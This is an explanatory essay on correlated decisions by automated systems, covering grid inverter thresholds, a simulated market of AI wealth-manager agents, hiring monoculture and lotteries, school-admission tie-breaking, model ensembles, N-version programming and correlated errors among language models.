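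The frequency of Europe's power grid stays near 50 hertz (cycles per second) when supply matches demand, and rises when supply exceeds demand. Germany's technical rules once required small solar installations to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. The rule was harmless while there were few installations. But by about 2011, a shutdown on a sunny day could have removed far more power than the continental grid's fast reserve for sudden losses, which is about 3 gigawatts. A small surplus could have turned into a large shortage and possibly a blackout. The inverters, which convert solar power for the grid, came from many manufacturers but had the same threshold.

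In 2012 the German government ordered changes to more than 300,000 existing installations so that their inverters would not all shut down at the same frequency. Some inverters reduce their output steadily as the frequency rises above 50.2 hertz, and others switch off at different points over a range of higher frequencies.

Suppose 12 gigawatts of solar power are running and the grid has a surplus of 1 gigawatt. If all 12 switch off at 50.2 hertz, the grid is suddenly 11 gigawatts short. If 1 gigawatt switches off at each of twelve thresholds, the first group removes the surplus, the frequency stops rising, and the other 11 gigawatts stay on. A random delay would have the same benefit only if the inverters checked the frequency again before switching off.

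The thousand companies could also vary their thresholds, with each agent waiting a different time before treating silence as a hardware failure. But if the thresholds never changed, the companies with the shortest ones would make most of the needless moves. Drawing a new threshold at random for each incident would spread those moves among the companies.

### Selling rules in a simulated market

Kohli, an independent researcher, compared varied thresholds, slower trading and several other remedies in a simulation of AI wealth managers. In the basic version, the agents together hold 5% of a market of 20 stocks, whose returns come from US data for 1990 to 2022. Each day runs as follows:

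1. Each agent forms an opinion of every stock. Part of this opinion is common to all AI models, part is specific to the provider's model, and part is specific to the client.
2. Some clients talk to their agents, more of them after large market moves, and those agents update their target portfolios.
3. Every agent applies its risk rules, if it has any. Half the agents cut their holdings when recent price swings exceed a target, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss.
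4. The agents trade the same day. Their combined orders move prices, which affect the next day's risk checks.

Kohli's main measure, which I'll call tail liquidation, is the five-day market fall caused by the agents' own trading that is exceeded only 1% of the time.

With agents holding 5% of the market, the figure was 1.4% in one set of runs and almost 2% in another with the same settings, so the absolute levels are approximate. The comparisons between remedies are more reliable because each pair of runs uses the same market history, clients and opinions.

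Tail liquidation rose from 0.6% when the agents held 1% of the market to 2.2% when they held 15%. It was also 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates.

The table shows the effect of each remedy. Client welfare is the yearly return minus trading costs and a deduction for risk. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

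| Remedy | Change in tail liquidation | Change in client welfare (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Limit on the agents' total trading | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| All three together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
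| Opinions more specific to each client | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |

Varying the settings of the risk rules achieved most of the reduction by itself. The effects of the three successful remedies overlap, since together they cut tail liquidation by less than the 76% expected if they had worked independently. The combination reduced it by 59 to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried. The effect on clients in those shorter comparisons was less certain, ranging from a loss of about 1 percentage point a year to a gain of 2.7, and none of the estimates was clearly different from zero. "No measurable cost" may therefore mean that the simulation was too noisy to detect a real one.

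The trading limit is the only one of the three remedies that an operator can't adopt alone. It caps the agents' trading once their combined orders reach 20% of normal daily volume, so someone has to add up orders across competing platforms. Kohli shows that the platforms could do this by sharing only an encrypted total, with random noise added to protect clients. With a million clients or more, the limit worked as well with the noisy total as with the exact one. The limit was active on 15% of days when used alone, and on fewer than 1% when the agents also used the other two remedies.

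### Why the place of the variation matters

The successful remedies changed how the agents sold. Those that changed the agents' opinions failed because opinions mostly move money from one stock to another, while the risk rules cause the market-wide selling. Using ten providers with different opinions doesn't help if the agents still read the same volatility figure and apply the same rule to it.

Random noise in the agents' opinions also leaves the common selling in place, because the independent errors nearly cancel across thousands of clients. Each client still pays for the pointless trades the noise causes. With the strongest noise, the agents replaced their portfolios about eleven times a year instead of about once.

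More surprisingly, making opinions more independent slightly increased tail liquidation. Kohli attributes this to how orders move prices in the model, where the effect grows with the square root of the accumulated imbalance between buying and selling. Suppose agents have bought a net 9 units of stock A and sold a net 9 units of stock B. A's price is then up by √9 = 3 and B's is down by 3. If the risk rules now make agents sell 7 units of each, A's imbalance falls to 2 and its price effect to 1.4, while B's imbalance goes from −9 to −16 and its price effect from −3 to −4. The two stocks fall by an average of 1.3. If neither had started with an imbalance, each would have fallen by √7, or 2.6. Common opinions create such offsetting imbalances, which cushion the market. When Kohli made price effects proportional to the imbalance instead, the cushioning largely disappeared, so it may not occur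 in real markets.

Even among selling rules, the best remedy depends on what triggers the selling. When every agent followed a volatility target, varying the settings cut tail liquidation by 65%, while spreading out trades cut it by only 19%. When every agent followed a loss limit, spreading out trades cut it by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect. Spreading out trades can't change a volatility figure that mostly reflects outside news, but different targets keep the agents from all responding to it at once. Loss limits already take effect at different times because clients hold different amounts of stock. A client with 90% in stocks loses 15% when the market falls by about 17%, but a client with 30% in stocks doesn't lose that much until the market falls by 50%.

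Kohli also replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the fast crash of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points without the three remedies and by 2.5 points with them, though the second figure is very uncertain. In the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, the agents didn't deepen the overall fall, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

These results come from simulated agents that follow fixed formulas, not from language models. The simulation also has no professional traders who might buy from the agents or sell ahead of them. The finding that providers don't matter depends on agents on every model using the same kinds of risk rules. If each provider's model chose its own rules, changing the mix of providers could vary the selling too.

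### When one provider fails

The mix of providers does matter if something goes wrong with only one of them. Kohli made the opinions from one provider's model too pessimistic for five days, as could happen if someone tampered with its news sources. The market fell as a result, and it fell further when that provider had a larger share of the agents.

| Agents receiving the false signal | Largest fall |
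|---|---|
| One of ten equal providers (10%) | 0.19% |
| Largest provider in the business market (40%) | 0.67% |
| Largest consumer provider (about 80%) | 1.05% |
| All providers, at today's consumer shares | 1.22% |
| All providers, with ten equal shares | 1.28% |

Having ten equal providers therefore protects against a fault in one model but not against bad information that reaches all of them. In that case, the three remedies for selling still reduced the fall from 1.22% to 0.64%.

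Kohli also recommends using a variety of models to reduce crowding in individual stocks, but the evidence is weaker. Switching to ten equal providers reduced this crowding by only 1 to 5%, while making opinions more specific to each client reduced it by 10 to 15%.

### When waiting is the wrong remedy

A ten-minute delay matters little to a driver, but some actions can't wait. If the data center really is failing, a random wait of up to a minute adds an average of 30 seconds to each company's outage. Britain exempts chargers that provide fast grid services because a delay would defeat their purpose. An operator can limit this harm by delaying only actions that are safe to postpone.

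Jitter also fails when agents gain an advantage by going first. Suppose the failure is real and the backup site has room for 100 companies. If a thousand agents wait random times of up to a minute, the places are gone after about six seconds. An agent that skips the wait is sure to get a place, while the others have about a 10% chance. Every company therefore has a reason to skip the wait, and if they all do, the site collapses as before.

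Metcalfe and Boggs recognized that a computer could take over the Ethernet cable by refusing to wait longer as traffic grew. Software in each computer prevented this, which was possible because one organization ran the network. In a falling market, an agent that sells immediately may likewise get a better price than those that spread their sales over five days. Kohli compares markets where all the agents sell slowly with markets where none do, so the gain in client welfare doesn't show that one client would be wise to wait while others sold.

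The window for random delays can also be too short for the load. Routers at Xerox took about 0.3 seconds to process an update, and Floyd and Jacobson calculated that the routers needed at least a second of randomness to avoid synchronizing. The necessary window grows with the number of machines, so the British government expected to revisit its ten-minute window. A company that deploys one agent among a thousand usually can't tell how many others will respond to the same event. It can use backoff if failed attempts are quick and harmless, but otherwise someone who can see the total load has to set the window.

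## Lotteries and random tie-breaking in selection

A job applicant whom every employer's agent scores just below the cutoff gets rejected everywhere. Employers can break this pattern by deciding close cases by lot, provided each one draws its own random numbers. Random delays wouldn't help, because the agents could read the application weeks apart and still all reject it.

A shared ranking can exclude the same people everywhere and lower the average quality of the people hired. A lottery helps only with the exclusion.

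### A better ranking that leaves both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. A firm can make its own ranking or use a more accurate one from an outside vendor. If both use the vendor's, they get the same ranking, including its mistakes.

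Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate shared ranking that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the two hires would be better on average if both firms made their own. The proof requires two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the runner-up on the same list.
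- The firm that hires second gets a better candidate on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings in which each pair of candidates placed in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a factor φ. Suppose the correct order, from best to worst, is Ann, Ben, Cal. With φ = 2, this order is twice as likely as an order with one pair reversed, and eight times as likely as the complete reverse. A ranking drawn from this model puts Ann first 57% of the time.

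Suppose each firm's own ranking has φ = 2, while the vendor's has φ = 2.2 and puts Ann first 60% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that only Ann would be any use, so each firm wants the best chance of hiring Ann. Counting both possible hiring orders, a firm's chances are as follows.

| | Competitor makes its own ranking | Competitor uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes its own ranking | 44.2% | 43.1% |
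| Firm uses the shared ranking | 46.3% | 43.8% |

A firm does better with the shared ranking whichever ranking the other firm uses. But if both firms use it, each has a 43.8% chance of hiring Ann, compared with 44.2% if both had made their own rankings.

When both firms use the shared ranking, neither hires Ann if it ranks her last, which happens 12.4% of the time. When each firm makes its own ranking, Ann goes unhired only if the first firm to choose picks Ben or Cal and the second firm ranks the other one above her. The probability of this is 2/7 × 5/21 with Ben picked first plus 1/7 × 1/3 with Cal picked first, or 11.6% in total.

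The loss is small and occurs only in a narrow range. In this example, both firms adopt the shared ranking and end up worse off only if it puts Ann first between about 59% and 62% of the time. If it does so more often, both gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples also include small losses. In one case with three candidates and normally distributed errors, the loss was about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm got an average quality of 0.551 instead of 0.552. The Mallows model permits much larger losses because it assumes that confusing an excellent candidate with a terrible one is no less likely than confusing two nearly equal candidates, which is hardly realistic.

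The effect disappears in the Plackett-Luce model, another standard description. This model fills a ranking from the top, drawing each name at random from the remaining candidates, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. Once the top candidate is hired, the next name on the old list is as good on average as the first name on a new one. A firm gains nothing from independence and should use the most accurate ranking it can get. Independence can even hurt. In one case with 15 candidates and errors that are more often extreme, the firm that hired second did better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

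In this theorem, separate rankings help because the other firm's separate evaluation of the candidates adds information. A lottery adds no information about the candidates, so if both firms drew lots between Ann and Ben, they would be no better at finding Ann. The argument for lotteries therefore depends on how they distribute rejections.

### Rejected by every employer

The systemic exclusion rate is the share of people rejected by every decision-maker they face. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which every company uses the same deterministic screening system with the same criteria, so each applicant gets interviews at all of the companies or none of them.

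Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same four employers, and each employer interviews 250 of them.

| How the four employers choose | No interview | One interview | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take the same top quarter | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| One lottery, which all four use | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| A separate lottery at each employer | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| Each takes a different quarter by agreement | 0% | 100% | 0% |

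The employers hold 1,000 interviews in total in every row. When they all take the same top quarter, 250 people get four interviews each. With separate lotteries, an applicant loses all four with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so about 684 people get at least one interview. The example shows how much of the exclusion comes from employers choosing the same people, though a lottery that ignores merit entirely would make little sense for most jobs.

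It also shows that one shared draw excludes as many people as one shared score.

### One lottery number or many

School admissions provide the best evidence on shared and separate draws, because cities have used both. Popular schools often have too few places for all the applicants with equal priority, so they break ties with lottery numbers. In the usual matching procedure, students apply to their first choices, and each school with too many applicants keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choices, where they may displace others, until no rejected student has another school to try.

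Under single tie-breaking, a student has the same lottery number at every school, while under multiple tie-breaking, each school draws its own number for the student. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) points out that if the schools have no other reason to prefer anyone, single tie-breaking gives them all the same ranking of students. Students then choose schools in order of their lottery numbers, starting with the best.

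New York gives each high school applicant a single lottery number. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues, 2026) simulated the city's admissions using preferences reconstructed from published totals. In the simulation, 1.5% of students with the best tenth of lottery numbers ended up without a place, compared with 44.1% of those with the worst tenth. The share who got their first choice was 72% in the best tenth and 13% in the worst.

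Chile draws separate lottery numbers, and the share of students getting their first choice was only 16 percentage points lower among the unluckiest tenth than among the luckiest. The two countries' systems differ in other ways, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reran Chile's actual applications with a single number per student. The share of students without a place rose by only 0.39 percentage points, but whether a student got a place depended far more on their draw.

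The single number had its own advantage, giving 56.1% of Chilean students their first choice, compared with 53.9% under separate numbers. With separate numbers, two students can each get a place at the school the other wanted, because each was lucky at a school lower on their list and unlucky at their first choice. Amsterdam switched from separate numbers to a single one in 2016, according to *Reducing the role of random numbers in matching algorithms for school admission* (2016). Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite a result by Nick Arnosti that students with short lists are more likely to get a place under a single number, and students with long lists under separate ones.

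Most selection falls between these extremes, with rankings that partly agree. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2025), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, modeled colleges whose rankings agree more closely about one group of applicants than about another. Applicants in the first group are more likely to end up with no place, because those in the second who are rejected by one college have a more independent chance at the next. This can happen even if every college ranks the two groups equally well overall, so auditing each college separately would not reveal the disparity. Castera and colleagues list shared algorithms as one possible cause of the difference in agreement, for instance if the data are more informative about some people than about others.

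AI agents at different employers could easily give an applicant the same lottery number by accident. If a vendor's software computes the number from the applicant's email address, every employer using that software will get the same one. GPT-6 Sol's agents acted together for the same reason when they shared an identifier. To prevent this, each employer's own system has to draw the number without using any information about the applicant.

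### Weighted and partial lotteries

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes two kinds of lottery that take merit or need into account. One is a weighted lottery, in which a person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. If three people with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 compete for one place, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%. If there are several places, the organizer draws one winner at a time and recalculates the remaining people's chances after each draw.

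A partial lottery selects at random only among candidates near the cutoff. Suppose an employer has 400 applicants and 100 interviews. In one version that Jain and colleagues tested, the employer invites the top 50 outright, fills the other 50 interviews by a weighted lottery among the next 100, and rejects the remaining 250.

If four employers do this with identical scores, and everyone in the draw has an even chance each time, about 6 of the 100 people in the draw lose all four times. Together with the 250 whom nobody considers, they bring the share of applicants rejected by every employer to 64%, down from 75%. Even with many more employers, the share couldn't fall below 62.5%, because those 250 would still have no chance. Widening the draw would help more people but be worse for the employer.

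Jain and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, a quarter of whom each decision-maker could select, to measure how much randomization lowers utility. They defined utility as the chance that a selected person would turn out to be suitable. The strength of people's claims followed a bell curve, and each decision-maker saw it with a small error of its own. The partial lottery above lowered expected utility by about 2%. For the same loss, the best of the partial lotteries they tried reduced the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20% when there were at least three decision-makers. Adding more randomness lowered utility disproportionately, and the loss from full weighted lotteries was especially large when places were scarce.

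They then used Swiss records from 2003 to choose which unemployed people should get help such as training. The aim was to reach those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year, as 44% of the people in the data did. Of the quarter of people a model rated most at risk, about 63% were long-term unemployed. Allocating half of the places by a lottery around the cutoff lowered this share by only 0.8%.

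A lottery can reduce accuracy even less if it includes only the people about whom the model is least certain. Jain and colleagues trained eleven versions of each model on different samples of the data. If all eleven put a person in the top quarter, that person got a place. If only some did, the person entered a lottery, with chances that depended on how many versions had put them there.

| Type of model | Places decided by lottery | Correct picks without a lottery | Lottery where versions disagree | Equally large lottery around the cutoff |
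|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

Giving out a third of the random forest's places by lottery would hardly lower its accuracy, partly because the model wasn't very good at telling people apart. Picking people entirely at random would have been right 44% of the time, and the best model was right only 64% of the time. A lottery would lower accuracy more where the predictions are better.

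### Ties, near-ties and clear differences

If two applicants have exactly the same score and the employer has no other information, choosing between them by lot doesn't lower the expected quality of the hire. A fixed tie-breaking rule can make different employers' decisions correlated again. If every employer's agent picks whoever applied first or comes first in the alphabet, for example, the same people lose every tie.

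Near-ties are probably much more common. Jain and colleagues cite a census dataset, often used to test income predictions, in which 95% of people have recorded characteristics that fit both high and low earners. A model may score one such person at 0.51 and another at 0.49, but the difference may depend on which records were in its training data. Training several versions of the model, as in the Swiss example, is one way to find out how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

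When the difference between candidates is clear, the loss from using a lottery depends on the kind of lottery. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and the table gives each one's chance of surviving with it. The loss is the drop in the expected survival rate compared with always choosing the patient with the higher chance.

| Chances of survival | Cost of a coin flip | Cost of a weighted lottery |
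|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 75% and 25% | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| 99% and 1% | 49 points | 1 point |

The coin flip loses more lives on average as the gap between the patients' chances of survival widens. The weighted lottery loses few when the gap is very small or very large, since a patient with a 1% chance of survival wins only 1% of the time. But the philosopher Brad Hooker objected that it would still be very unfair if such a patient did win.

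A weighted lottery also produces worse outcomes when there are many weak candidates. If one patient has a 99% chance of survival and 99 others have a 1% chance each, the 99 together have as much weight as the one, who therefore loses half the time. The expected survival rate falls from 99% to 50%. This is a strong practical reason to keep clear cases out of the draw, particularly for an employer with hundreds of unsuitable applicants.

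### What one hiring vendor's records show

Little evidence exists on how often applicants are rejected by one employer after another, because a single employer can't see other employers' decisions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022.

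Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in the pymetrics database. The model then recommended or rejected each application. It rejected 41.8% on average, and a human was unlikely to review those.

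Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% would have got none. The actual rate of repeated rejection was also significantly higher than the more careful baseline Bommasani and colleagues used, which accounts for each position's own rejection rate. Among people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but that is only about 20 of 522 people. Most applicants (84%) applied for just one position.

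The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, but few applicants were assessed by the same model at two of them, so most of the repeated rejection came from different models. These models still used the same game results for each applicant, because pymetrics stored the results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days.

It is harder to say how much of the repetition the shared vendor caused. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious résumés to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of repeated rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. But Kline's team designed the résumés to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ. If some people are less suited to most of the jobs they apply for, even employers who judge them separately will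 tend to reject the same ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality and acknowledge that this limits their conclusions about repeated rejection.

They also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. An applicant would have needed to apply to 25 models related to their actual applications to bring the chance of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

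The findings on race don't depend on repeated rejection. Under US guidelines, regulators may investigate if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Every racial group passed this test when all positions were combined, but 10.6% of individual positions failed it for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. The positions that failed for Black applicants received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, and those that failed for Asian applicants received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants. Failing the test doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and only about 40% of applicants had reported their race.

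A lottery among applicants who scored just under the cutoff would have let some of them through, but it wouldn't have corrected a model that scores one group too low. Each employer could have run its own lottery, which could have reduced repeated rejection without any change at pymetrics.

### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (a coauthor of the two-firm theorem) doubt that monoculture excludes more people, since the number of jobs stays the same. With three candidates and two firms that hire one each, a shared ranking can take six forms, and any given candidate goes without a job in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and the candidate goes without a job in 12, so the risk is one in three either way. With separate rankings, a candidate can miss out without being near the bottom of every list. If each firm has a different favorite, a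 candidate whom they all rank second can end up jobless.

If the four employers in the interview example have 200 jobs between them, they hire 200 people under either system, so Hedden and Raghavan's argument is a good reply to anyone who reads the fall from 75% to 32% as a fall in unemployment. They concede that an interview can be useful as practice or encouragement, but they think the benefit is small if no job follows. Their argument is weaker where one person's success doesn't use up a place. They give the example of film awards, where every jury could honor the same actor.

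Even if the number of people without jobs stays the same, it matters whether they are the same people every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms don't guarantee that this group will change. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B is still jobless. But under a shared ranking, the person without a job always changes when the person at the bottom does.

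But this argument is about different deterministic algorithms, and a lottery does produce turnover among the people in it. Someone with an even chance each year has only about a 3% chance of losing five years in a row. Hedden and Raghavan themselves note that a monoculture needn't be deterministic. Employers could therefore keep one good shared model and add separate lotteries for close cases, which would address the worry about repeated exclusion while keeping the model's accuracy in all other cases.

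Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a shared algorithm leaves people with less control over their lives. Separate evaluations let a rejected applicant learn from the experience and do better at the next firm, but they also favor people who can send many applications, and those people tend to be better off. Separate lotteries have the same drawback. If each application has an independent 25% chance, someone who applies to four employers has a 68% chance of at least one interview, and someone who applies to ten has a 94% chance. People may also be more tempted to game a shared algorithm by raising their scores without becoming better candidates, but Hedden and Raghavan think applicants could do this by studying a single firm's algorithm too. They conclude that these considerations don't clearly favor either system.

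### Whether chance is fair

The best-known moral argument for lotteries comes from the philosopher John Broome. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them ignores what the other is owed. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. The case for weighting the lottery rests on his further point that if equal claims call for equal chances, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance at all.

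Hedden and Raghavan answer that Broome asserts this last step without arguing for it. Perhaps fairness requires giving the kidney to whoever has the stronger claim, even if the difference is slight. They also point out that giving everyone some chance isn't necessarily fairer than giving some people none. If the fair chances for two people are 90% and 10%, then 100% and 0% is closer to those chances than an even split. This is a sound objection to tossing a coin between unequal candidates, but a much weaker one to a lottery with suitable weights.

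Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make a different argument, which considers many decisions together. They object to a system that shuts the same people out everywhere, even if those people don't belong to any one social group. In later work that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that the excluded could reasonably reject such a system if an alternative with little downside would reduce the exclusion instead of shifting it to others. Creel prefers that each firm randomize. This argument doesn't depend on Broome's theory of claims, but it does assume that the lottery has little downside and that being considered has some value.

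One objection to lotteries is that they are arbitrary, and that a rejected applicant can't question or improve the result as they perhaps could with a score. Jain and colleagues reply that a precise cutoff is often arbitrary too, but less visibly. When eleven versions of a model disagree about someone, the choice of version decides the outcome, and an employer who keeps using that version repeats the arbitrary choice with every application. Other researchers they cite would instead respond to such disagreements by training models to vary less or by making no prediction about the people concerned. The employer would still have more plausible applicants than interviews.

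Jain and colleagues argue that inconsistent human judgment is no substitute for deliberate randomization, because people tend to share prejudices and so place the bad outcomes on the same groups.

It is less certain that the public would accept lotteries in hiring. Institutions have used them to admit students to public schools and medical schools and to allocate scarce COVID-19 treatments, so people sometimes tolerate chance in serious matters. But this doesn't show how the losers felt, and job applicants may expect to be judged on merit more than parents applying to public schools do. Explaining the draw may also matter. When New York first released students' lottery numbers in 2021, it gave little guidance on what they meant. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say this probably helped the more privileged families who could work it out.

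Even advocates of randomization would keep chance out of some decisions. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials because a court has to establish what each defendant did, which doesn't depend on how the defendant compares with anyone else.

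## Using different models instead of one

Lotteries and random delays don't change the agents' judgment, so they can't correct an error the agents share. Using different models can correct it, but only to the extent that the models fail on different cases, and they often fail on the same ones.

### Averaging different predictions

A group of models whose outputs someone combines is called an ensemble. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact formula for ensembles that average numerical predictions. Let f be the true value, vᵢ the prediction of model i, and v̄ the average prediction. The squared error of each model is

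(f − vᵢ)² = (f − v̄)² + 2(f − v̄)(v̄ − vᵢ) + (v̄ − vᵢ)²

Now average this over all the models. The first term on the right is the ensemble's own squared error, which is the same in every line. The middle term disappears, because the predictions above the average exactly offset those below it. The last term becomes the average squared distance between the predictions and their mean, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity and which measures disagreement. Therefore

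ensemble error = average member error − disagreement

Suppose three models predict how long a network stall will last, and the true answer is 10 seconds.

| Predictions (seconds) | Average prediction | Average member error | Disagreement | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 10, 16 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 12, 15, 18 | 15 | 31 | 6 | 25 |
| 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

In the first row, the errors nearly cancel. In the second, the models disagree but all err in the same direction, so averaging helps little. Because disagreement can't be negative, the ensemble's error is never larger than the average error of its members. It can still be larger than the best member's error, as in the first row, where one model was exactly right.

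The formula doesn't apply to operators who act separately, because nobody averages their agents' predictions. If three companies each use one of the models in the first row, their average error is 15, and the disagreement between the models doesn't reduce it. The disagreement only affects how many companies make the same mistake. If each company moves its servers whenever its agent expects a stall of more than 12 seconds, one company moves in the first row and all three move in the last. A company that wants the lower error has to run several models itself and combine their answers.

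### Programs written separately

Engineers have tested a similar idea on ordinary software since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. If three programs each fail independently on 1% of cases, at least two fail together on only 0.03%.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed less than 1% of the time.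 But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed by then each appeared in programs from both universities, so having the same teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

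*Builder, Defender, Breaker* traces the mathematics of this explanation to Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of cases, but only within the same hard tenth of the cases, where each fails 10% of the time. Even if they fail independently on each hard case, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of all cases. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate. But if the second program uses a different method and fails only within a separate tenth of the cases, the two never fail together. Littlewood and Miller showed that requiring different methods can in principle make joint failures rarer in this way than they would be if the programs failed independently.

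Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment had led Knight and Leveson to reject the assumption that versions fail independently, but only for the one problem they tested. They warned that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did not conclude that voting is useless.

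Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Each of 23 models, running in one of five coding tools, tried to write the program in three programming languages, making 69 attempts. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. More than half of the 48 never failed in the million further tests. But two or more programs failed on 429 of those tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

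Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Agents built on different companies' models made this mistake in all three languages. There were 158 pairs of programs by different agents in which both programs had failures, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed exactly the same tests.

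Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But 218 of the 387 came from one program that failed 10,469 times, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average, nearly as often as a typical faulty program, because voting gives no protection when two of the three programs share a fault.

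Cost used to be a major obstacle to this method, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions much cheaper, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

### Language models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

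In the second dataset, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

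Agreement on wrong answers doesn't prove that models share a defect. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models may choose those when they make mistakes. Agreement also depends on the options models are given. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), three strong models agreed on more than 75% of their shared errors when they had to choose, compared with 50% by chance. When models could decline to choose, they agreed less often than chance would predict.

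This measure also leaves out how often two models miss the same question. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time might both be wrong on only 1% of questions, even if they always give the same wrong answer then. Matching wrong answers are a problem for an operator who takes a vote, because they can win it. They matter less to a job applicant who needs only one of several employers to judge the application correctly, since all wrong rejections are equally bad.

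Kim and colleagues simulated that applicant's situation with real résumés, with each employer interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had all used one model, 75% of the applicants would have received no interviews. With 20 different models, about 20% received none. Completely independent choices would have reduced that to 0.3%, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. Using different models therefore removed most of the exclusion in this simulation, even though the models' errors were correlated.

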